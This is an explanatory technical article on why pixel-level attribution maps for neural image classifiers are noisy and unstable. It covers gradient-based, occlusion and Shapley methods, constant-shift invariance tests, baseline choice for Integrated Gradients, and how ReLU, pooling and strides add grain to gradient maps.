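# Why pixel-level explanations of image classifiers are noisy and unstable

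## What a pixel-level explanation is and what is said to be wrong with it

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each class, such as gazelle, fireboat or pneumonia. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A pixel-level explanation of that prediction is a set of numbers, one per pixel, that measure how much each pixel mattered to the score. Researchers call these numbers an attribution map or saliency map, and usually draw them as a heatmap over the picture. They hope that a person can glance at the heatmap and tell whether the score for "pneumonia" depends on the lungs or on some quirk of the X-ray machine.

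In practice, many of the heatmaps consist largely of scattered dots, and two pictures that look identical to a person can produce quite different heatmaps.

### From two weights to 150,528 pixel values

The idea of scoring inputs comes from linear models, where it works well. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The two weights describe the model completely. An extra dollar in the first investment adds 1.05 dollars, and an extra dollar in the second adds 10. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, multiplying each weight by its input splits the total of 115,000 dollars into 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. The second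 investment ranks higher by sensitivity, the effect of a small change in an input, while the first ranks higher by contribution, the amount of the total that came from each input. Both rankings are correct, and attribution methods for images also differ in which of these two quantities they measure.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, list three reasons why a linear model is interpretable. Its inputs correspond to things someone observed. Each weight gives the direction and size of one input's effect. The model adds these effects together, so a reader can consider each input separately.

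A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its input dimension $d$, the number of values in one input, is 150,528. Even a linear model would have 150,528 weights, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect each weight. Their example of a good explanation has three entries: sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. It is also hard to judge whether a single pixel value should matter, because the same position can hold part of a gazelle's ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

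A neural network is also not linear, so the other two reasons do not hold. The effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so no pixel has a fixed weight, and the separate effects no longer add up to the score. Every method below produces one number per pixel (or per patch) from a model that contains no such numbers.

### How the methods compute their scores

$S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on an image $x$ with values $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $R_i$ is the attribution assigned to $x_i$.

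The simplest method is the pixel gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel value changes:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived the gradient map from the linear case. Near a given image, a linear function approximates the network, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They took the absolute values of the weights and kept the largest across the three colour channels, which leaves one number per pixel. The whole map takes a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training.

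Gradient×input turns this sensitivity into an estimated contribution:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The resulting maps look sharper, though some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, no matter how much the classifier relies on it.

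Both methods use the gradient at one point, and a gradient can be zero where the input plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of any signal and is often all black. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies by the difference between the two:

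$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. In general the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations per image.

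Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score without an explicit gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score as the "relevance" of the last neuron and pass it back layer by layer, under the rule that each layer's total must stay the same. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends to each neuron $i$ that feeds it the share

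$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. Each neuron adds up what it receives, and the totals that reach the pixels form the map. The basic version is less independent of gradients than it looks: Shrikumar and colleagues showed that it reduces to gradient×input when the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as the very common ReLU is.

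The remaining approach is to hide part of the image and measure how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) brings 26 such methods into one framework. The oldest relevant here is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. In the pixel-by-pixel version, a pixel's attribution is the score of the intact image minus the score with that pixel set to zero.

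LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many parts of the image at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible, and the weights of this model are the explanation. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and only a few superpixels (ten, in one of their examples) may have a non-zero weight.

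SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Let $f(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $M$ be the number of features. The attribution of feature $i$ is its average effect on being added to every possible set of the others:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} \Big( f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \Big)$$

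The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so nobody computes this exactly for an image. Kernel SHAP estimates it with a regression like LIME's, but weights the copies differently.

SmoothGrad is an add-on to the gradient methods. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, make $n$ copies of the image, add fresh random noise $\varepsilon_j$ to each, and average the resulting maps:

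$$R_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values worked well, judged by eye, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little further difference.

Most of this variety disappears on a linear model. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, the basic form of LRP and single-pixel occlusion give identical maps there if they all use a baseline of zero. On a real network, the maps can differ even when the methods are implemented correctly, because one number per pixel cannot record how pixels act in combination.

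### Who still uses them

These methods are old by machine-learning standards, but they are still used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for software that analyses tissue slides, covers saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It advises SmoothGrad users to report their noise settings and check that the maps are stable across hospitals. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes saliency maps as widely used with chest X-ray models so that clinicians can check that a prediction is based on the lungs.

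In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps help to spot wrong decisions. They trained two chest X-ray classifiers and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two others. For each map, they measured how strongly it concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector that already used the model's own confidence improved the area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by at most 0.011. This suggests that a plausible-looking heatmap is weak evidence of a correct prediction. The result is not specific to pixel gradients, because some of the maps came from Grad-CAM, a related but coarser method that uses the network's internal feature maps.

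As recently as 2025, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues called attribution methods "highly non-robust" in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They proposed a way to certify which pixels keep their importance when the image changes slightly, and tested it with 12 attribution methods on five classifiers of everyday photographs. One of the classifiers was a vision transformer, a newer type of network than most of the methods were designed for.

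### The 2018 claim

In their paper on self-explaining networks, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue for explaining predictions with a few learned concepts instead of pixels. They write that raw inputs are the natural basis for an explanation when they are few and individually meaningful. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, however, raw features often lead to "noisy explanations that are sensitive to imperceptible artifacts in the data". These explanations are also usually "hard to analyze coherently", and they are not robust to "simple transformations such as constant shifts". This lack of robustness "is amplified for high-dimensional inputs".

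The support for these five complaints is uneven. The paper does not measure visual noise, but shows heatmaps of handwritten digits and small photographs that readers can judge for themselves. It argues that pixel-level explanations are hard to analyse coherently because people understand images through strokes, textures and shapes. A doctor looking for a tumour, for example, considers how rugged or elongated the tissue is, not how bright one pixel is. That seems right about people, but it does not establish that a classifier works the same way.

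Sensitivity to imperceptible artifacts has the best support, since the authors ran experiments in which faint noise barely changed the prediction but visibly changed the explanations. They ran no experiments on constant shifts, where the same fixed amount is added to every input and the network is adjusted to keep its outputs the same. For these they cite one earlier paper, by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues.

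The claim about dimension is the weakest. The authors cite their own stability experiments, which compare datasets that differ in more than dimension. A companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), tests explanations of random forests trained on small tables of data, a logistic regression on criminal-risk records, a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, and a much deeper network on 224×224 photographs. The number of inputs differs across these cases, but so do the type of model, the task and, in places, the explanation methods. The photographs also took so much computation that the paper covers only a few and shows the result for one, a picture of a dog. Isolating the effect of dimension would require keeping the pictures and the type of network the same and changing only the resolution, which the authors did not do.

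### Method, model or unit

Even when a complaint about these maps is accurate, the fault may lie with either the explanation method or the network. Smilkov and colleagues noted in 2017 that the scattered dots might reflect a flaw in the gradient as a measure of importance, or the network might really base its decision on scattered pixels. In the second case a noisy map would be faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model actually uses. Inspecting the maps does not settle which explanation is right. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their expectations, and so may give a lower rating to a method that reflects the network more closely. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test and reported that none they could think of distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model, or either of these from the side effects of altering the image.

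There are three candidates: the pixel as a unit of explanation, the model, and the explanation method. Each has something against it already.

If scoring individual pixels causes the problem, scoring larger units should help even when the model and the method stay the same. Ancona and colleagues saw a similar effect with occlusion, where the map centred on the main subject only when the grey patches were large. But larger units are evidently not enough on their own, because LIME scores superpixels and in the companion paper it was still among the methods that faint noise disturbed most.

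If the problem comes from the model, a differently trained network should give better maps under the same method. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made the pixel gradients look cleaner. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should include noisy pixels if the classifier does give weight to background noise, and to different noise in different images. They think the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model probably wants to see those pixels, while someone trying to learn about the object in the picture wants only what the model uses consistently.

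The explanation method is the easiest of the three to show at fault, at least in principle. If two networks give the same output for every corresponding pair of images, but a method produces different maps for them, the difference cannot come from how the networks behave. A constant shift creates this situation.

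## Adding a constant to every image changes some explanations but not the prediction

Some programs store a black pixel as 0 and a white one as 1. Others store black as −1 and white as 0, which is the same picture with 1 subtracted from every value. With a small adjustment, a network built for one encoding makes the same predictions with the other. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) used such pairs of networks to test explanation methods.

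### Why the prediction stays the same

A neuron in the first layer multiplies the pixel values $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$. Suppose someone adds a fixed vector $m$ to every image and replaces the neuron's bias with $b - w \cdot m$. The neuron then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

which is what it computed before. If every first-layer neuron gets this adjustment, all the later activations and the class scores stay the same. The pixel gradient stays the same too, because the weights and activations that determine it have not changed. The shift is "constant" in the sense that every image gets the same $m$. The values in $m$ may differ from pixel to pixel.

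The problem appears even in a model with two inputs, $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, and no bias. For the input (0.5, 1), the output is 4 and gradient×input gives the scores (1, 3). If we subtract 1 from both inputs and add a bias of 5 to compensate, the input becomes (−0.5, 0) and the output is still −1 + 0 + 5 = 4, but the scores become (−1, 0). The second input's score has dropped from three quarters of the output to zero, and the first input's score has changed sign.

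The new scores add up to −1, and the other 5 is in the bias, which a pixel map leaves out. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proposes assigning scores to the biases too. That would account for the missing 5, but the split between inputs and bias would still depend on the encoding.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that an explanation should change under a transformation of the input only if the model's behaviour does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already proposed a similarly named rule, implementation invariance, under which two networks with equal outputs for every input must get equal explanations. That rule does not cover this case, because the two networks give equal outputs when one receives the original image and the other the shifted version, but different outputs when both receive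 the same pixel values.

### Which methods pass the test

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on digits with pixel values encoded from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for digits encoded from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases. Both networks classify 98.3 per cent of digits correctly. An explanation method passes if it produces the same map for a digit in both encodings.

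They also tried a second shift, in which $m$ is a checkerboard image. The table shows the results for each method. The checkerboard entries in the first row follow from the algebra above.

| Method | Same shift in every pixel | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | same map | same map |
| Gradient×input | different map | different map |
| LRP (basic form) | different map | different map |
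| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | different map | different map |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same map | different map |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

Guided Backprop computes a modified gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, and PatternNet looks for the input patterns that stimulate a neuron. Neither method multiplies by the pixel values, so the shift does not change their maps. Gradient×input does, so it cannot highlight pixels whose value is zero, which are black in the first encoding and fully white in the second. LRP fails in the same way because its basic form reduces to gradient×input on a ReLU network like this one.

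The two versions of Integrated Gradients differ only in whether the baseline changes with the shift. The "black" baseline is an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, recalculated after the shift. It is therefore 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, and the difference between image and baseline stays the same. The zero baseline stays at 0 in both, so the difference includes the shift. The black baseline fails when a checkerboard is added to every image, because a uniform image no longer corresponds to a black picture, and the resulting map of a digit contains a checkerboard.

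PatternAttribution, a method related to LRP, passes every test. It estimates its reference point from the covariance between the pixels and a neuron's output across the dataset, and adding a constant to every image does not change that covariance.

Whether the constant changes SmoothGrad's explanation depends on the method SmoothGrad is applied to. The explanation stays the same with plain gradients and changes with gradient×input, because averaging over noisy copies of the image reduces random variation but does not remove a shift that is the same in every copy.

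The 2018 complaint about constant shifts is too broad. It applies to methods that multiply by the pixel value or by its distance from a fixed zero, but not to plain gradients. Kindermans and colleagues also present their results as side-by-side heatmaps without measuring how much the maps differ. The heatmaps are enough to show that a method fails, but not to rank the failures.

### A shift that draws a cat

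The same algebra allows someone to choose what the map will show. If $g$ is the pixel gradient and $\hat{s}$ is the map that they want for a particular image $x$, they can set

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{g} - x$$

where the division is pixel by pixel. The shifted image is then $\hat{s}/g$, and multiplying it by the gradient gives $\hat{s}$. In the two-input model, suppose that someone wants the scores to be (10, 0). The shift is (4.5, −1), the new input is (5, 0) and the new bias is −6. The output is still 4.

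Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the constant. They limited the shift in each pixel to between −0.3 and 0.3, because otherwise the map would have shown only the cat and not the digit. The cat appeared in the explanations from gradient×input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, but not in those from PatternAttribution.

This attack is possible but not very likely, because whoever carries it out must control both the preprocessing and the network's biases. It is also harder to hide in a convolutional network, the usual kind for photographs, because such a network applies the same bias at every position in the image. Changing that bias can cancel a uniform shift, at least away from the edges, but cancelling a pattern such as a cat would require an extra step that subtracts it. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would notice a cat in the explanation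 of a digit. They worry more about audio and language models, where nobody can check the result by looking at it.

### The reply that the baseline sets the question

Defenders of Integrated Gradients have a good answer to the zero-baseline result, which is that an attribution explains why the output differs from the output at the baseline. In the two-input model, an input of (0, 0) in the original encoding gives an output of 0, so the scores (1, 3) explain why the output is 4 instead of 0. In the shifted encoding, (0, 0) corresponds to (1, 1) in the original, where the output is 5. The scores (−1, 0) explain why the output is 4 instead of 5, since the first input is half a unit lower than at the baseline, which reduces the output by 1, and the second is the same. Both explanations are correct. If 0 is black and 1 is white in the original encoding, the first explanation compares the picture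 with a black image and the second with a white one.

The formal version of this argument is called affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as the idea that a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution. A model that takes temperature as an input should give the same explanation in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, provided the baseline is converted along with the input. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom for shifts because shifting the input and baseline together changes neither the difference $x - x'$ nor the gradients along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) contains a proof for a whole family of such methods, six years before the MNIST experiment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution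 Method*, show that among methods that accumulate gradients along one path on which no input reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and a symmetry requirement.

The reply seems right for Integrated Gradients. Shifting the image but leaving the baseline at zero is like converting a patient's temperature to Fahrenheit and still comparing it with the Celsius norm of 37. Even adding a checkerboard to the image leaves the explanation unchanged if the same checkerboard is added to the black baseline. The reply is much weaker for gradient×input and basic LRP, because their formulas have a built-in zero reference that the user can't shift.

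It also requires the user to know which comparison a heatmap makes. In some fields there is a sensible way to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a person refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no attribution, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) reports on a network that estimates the global warming signal from a map of one year's temperatures. Its attributions differed substantially between baselines because the baselines corresponded to different scientific questions, and the paper says researchers had overlooked this dependence.

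### What to compare a photograph with

For photographs, it is much less clear what the baseline should be, because it is hard to say what missing information looks like. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar level of 0. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, even though it is the reason the model predicts danger. Similarly, when Integrated Gradients uses a single-colour baseline, pixels of that colour get an attribution of 0. With a black baseline, this happens to the black parts of a killer whale.

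They discuss several alternatives, and most have a drawback of their own:

- The valid image farthest from the original has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it does not represent absence.
- A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred.
- Random noise will match some pixels by chance and miss those, unless the user averages over many samples.

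The remaining option is to use other photographs as baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduces expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. This should also handle constant shifts, including the checkerboard and the cat, because a shift added to every image is also added to the baselines. PatternAttribution passes the constant-shift test for a similar reason, since it also takes its reference from the data.

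It is harder to establish whether these baselines give better explanations, and Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline. They took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, so the test also requires choosing a baseline. When they removed pixels by blurring them, the blurred baseline was among the best. In another version of the test, they blanked out a box around the centre of the attributions, and every baseline did only slightly better than a random map. They suspect this is because the main object is usually in the middle of the picture.

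Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets, which had between 11 and 561 features. The choice of baseline again made a large difference, but the ranking changed. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, was often no better than random. A constant baseline did well, but the researchers had rescaled the continuous features to average zero. A baseline of zero therefore meant an average value, so this result is little evidence in favour of using black images as baselines.

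In more recent work, Integrated Gradients still depends on the choice of baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested this on 500 photographs with one network, ResNet18. It scored each map by how well the map's ranking of pixels predicted the effect of revealing or deleting them (higher is better). Standard Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image, so changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight line from baseline to image with a different path, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345, which suggests that part of the sensitivity comes from the path.

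*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological" and notes that it remains the default in many implementations. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes searching for a baseline on the model's decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. *FRInGe* (2026) describes most existing remedies as ways of averaging over baselines or weighting them. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose which baselines to include.

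### Moving the picture instead of changing its values

A related test uses a single network and transforms the image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) cite the constant-shift result as a starting point and study networks whose predictions do not change when the input moves. If a photograph of a T-shirt moves three pixels to the right and the prediction stays the same, the heatmap should also move three pixels to the right, a property they call equivariance. Other kinds of explanation, such as a list of the most influential training examples, should not change at all, which is called invariance. They measure equivariance as the similarity between the heatmap of the shifted image and the original image's heatmap after the same shift, with 1 as a perfect match.

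The baseline matters here too. Gradient SHAP, a sampling method related to expected gradients, and Feature Permutation, which shuffles feature values, both consistently failed. They use random baselines, which do not stay the same when the picture moves. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend a baseline that the transformation leaves unchanged, and a uniform image meets that condition for sideways movement. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to average over training images, so a baseline that suits one kind of transformation may not suit another.

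They also found that plain gradients can be unreliable when a network is only approximately invariant to movement or rotation, as most real networks are. The predictions of such networks hardly changed when the image was moved or rotated, but their gradient maps no longer reliably moved or rotated with it. In one network tracked through training, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the gradients lost their equivariance. Plain gradients pass the constant-shift test because the two networks' outputs match exactly, but networks whose outputs are only close can still have very different gradients.

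### Whether the number of pixels matters

Constant shifts do not need a high-dimensional input to cause trouble. The example above has two inputs, and one would be enough.

For gradient×input, the size of the effect is easy to work out, because the gradient stays the same. Adding $c$ to every pixel changes the score of pixel $i$ by $c\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is its gradient. The scores therefore move by a total of

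$$|c| \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i|$$

In a linear model the gradients are the weights, so the total is $|c|$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-input model this is 1 × (2 + 3) = 5, because the first score fell by 2 and the second by 3. The sum can grow as pixels are added, depending on how quickly the individual weights shrink.

But the absolute scores in the original map also add up over all the pixels, to $\sum |g_i|\,x_i$, which cannot exceed $\sum |g_i|$ if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A shift of −1 therefore always changes the scores by at least this original total, whether the image has two pixels or 150,528 values. Relative to that total, there is no reason to expect constant shifts to do more damage in higher dimensions. Kindermans and colleagues did not test this, since they ran the shift experiments on digits of a single size.

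Dimension probably matters more for choosing a baseline. Someone with ten medical measurements can choose a normal value for each, but nobody can do that for every pixel in a photograph. Using the average of the data is also risky. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that in high dimensions the average is often a state that never occurs, so the explanation may depend on how the network responds to an input unlike anything in its training data.

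## How a network's layers put noise into its pixel gradients

Plain pixel gradients pass the constant-shift test, but their maps often look like television static, even when the prediction is correct. The backward pass computes these gradients by working from the class score back through every layer to the pixels, and several kinds of layer add fine-grained noise along the way.

### The gradient jumps when a unit switches

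A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, it lets the gradient through if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient stays constant. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps, although the class score changes continuously.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how often this happens. Their simplest network takes a single number $x$ and has one hidden layer. If unit $i$ switches on at $x = b_i$ and has output weight $w_i$, the derivative is

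$$f'(x) = \sum_{i:\, b_i < x} w_i$$

As $x$ increases, the derivative gains one random weight at each threshold, so it follows a random walk. Nearby inputs still have similar gradients, because their sums share most of their terms. In a network with 24 layers of 200 units, however, the gradients at 256 evenly spaced inputs looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The rate of decay follows from counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs, as if coin flips decided. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is open for each input and $(1/4)^L$ is open for both. Only the shared paths make the two gradients correlate, so the correlation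 is

$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

Skip connections slow this decay by adding a layer's input to its output through a bypass, which is the same for both network inputs. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1 + 1 = 2$ and the covariance between the two gradients by $1 + \tfrac12$, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$. Real residual networks, which have skip connections, usually also have batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer. The correlation then falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales what each layer adds to the bypass.

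| Network | Correlation | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Skip connections only | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | practically 0 |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These results describe untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The coin-flip assumption also does not hold for two nearly identical photographs, because most units are in the same state for both. The theorem compares the gradient at two inputs, so it does not directly describe static, which is a difference between neighbouring pixels in a single map.

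Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that because neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, sharp changes in a network's function appear as fine grain in its gradient map. To test this, they trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. They replaced ReLU with softplus, which rounds off ReLU's kink at zero, and varied how sharp the bend was. On four datasets, the maps became grainier as softplus approached ReLU.

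In networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the average spatial frequency of the gradient map, a measure of its graininess, was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a smooth activation, in the paper's units. So ReLU's kinks affect graininess in trained networks too. Depth had little effect on the high-frequency end of the spectrum, so the exponential decay in untrained networks does not reliably predict how grainy a trained network's maps will be.

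### Pooling and strides leave a grid

Most convolutional networks shrink the picture in stages. A 2×2 max-pooling layer keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values and drops the rest. Only the largest value affected the output, so in the backward pass it receives the whole gradient. Average-pooling gives a quarter of the gradient to each position. If a gradient of 8 arrives at one block, the two layers pass back

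$$\text{max: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{average: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When a gradient of 8 passes back through a 2×2 pooling window, max-pooling sends all of it to the position that had the largest value, while average-pooling sends 2 to each of the four positions. After five such stages with no other layers in between, max-pooling would put the entire gradient on one of 1,024 positions, and average-pooling would spread it evenly over all of them. In a real network, the convolutions between the stages spread the gradient out again, but only over a few pixels at a time.

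A strided convolution, which moves its filter several pixels at a time, also tends to put a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, whatever the picture shows. This happens when the filter covers some pixels more often than others. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice in each direction and the rest once.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the fine-grained variation in explanation maps with a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves from coarse to fine. Across 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more power in the fine waves than maps from methods that hide parts of the image. The researchers then traced the gradient back through ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. Power in the fine waves jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly level in between. An untrained ResNet50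 had a similar profile, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than from training.

Replacing the max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling clearly reduced the fine-grained power. Because both kinds of layer changed at once, this result does not show how much each contributed. An experiment on VGG16, an older network without skip connections, gives a partial answer. Max-pooling that moved one pixel at a time, and so did not shrink the picture, added less grain than max-pooling that moved two. Moving four made little further difference. Taking a maximum is therefore only part of the problem, and it adds more grain when the layer also skips positions.

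### Whether the grain means anything

If the grain came only from the architecture, removing it should lose little information about the model. Muzellec and colleagues tested this by removing the fine waves from the gradient $g$ and measuring how much less accurately it predicted changes in the score. The prediction is that a small change $\varepsilon$ in the image changes the score by about $g \cdot \varepsilon$. Even when they kept only the coarsest waves, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave much larger errors. They conclude that the fine grain is uninformative and can count as noise.

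The fine grain in a pixel gradient is part of the true gradient, so altering the pixels in exactly that pattern would change the network's score. A smooth change to the image cannot reveal the grain, because the grain's positive and negative parts cancel out. The grain seems to have little effect on how the score responds to most image changes, perhaps because real photographs rarely vary in that pattern.

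Muzellec and colleagues also turned the filter into an explanation method, FORGrad. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then tested it on other images. The score is the result of revealing pixels in order of attribution minus the result of deleting them in the same order, so higher is better. The last two columns are for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling.

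| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet50, filtered | Transformer | Transformer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient×input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

RISE, which hides random parts of the image, was the best method overall on ResNet50. It scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds and the filtered pixel gradient took less than one.

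Some of the improvement is expected because the researchers tuned the cut-off to this score. Filtering made almost no difference on a second measure, which compares attributions with the effect of hiding random sets of pixels. Muzellec and colleagues think the measure is at fault, and they have some evidence, since meaningless fine-grained maps scored 0.31 on it and meaningless smooth ones only 0.14.

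### Irrelevant features that pass through

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, object that researchers had based new methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously tested, including jumps in the gradient. They hypothesize that the noise arises because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU unit switches on whenever its input is positive, even if the feature it detects is irrelevant to the class. If wallpaper behind a dog switches on an edge detector, some gradient can flow back to the wallpaper.

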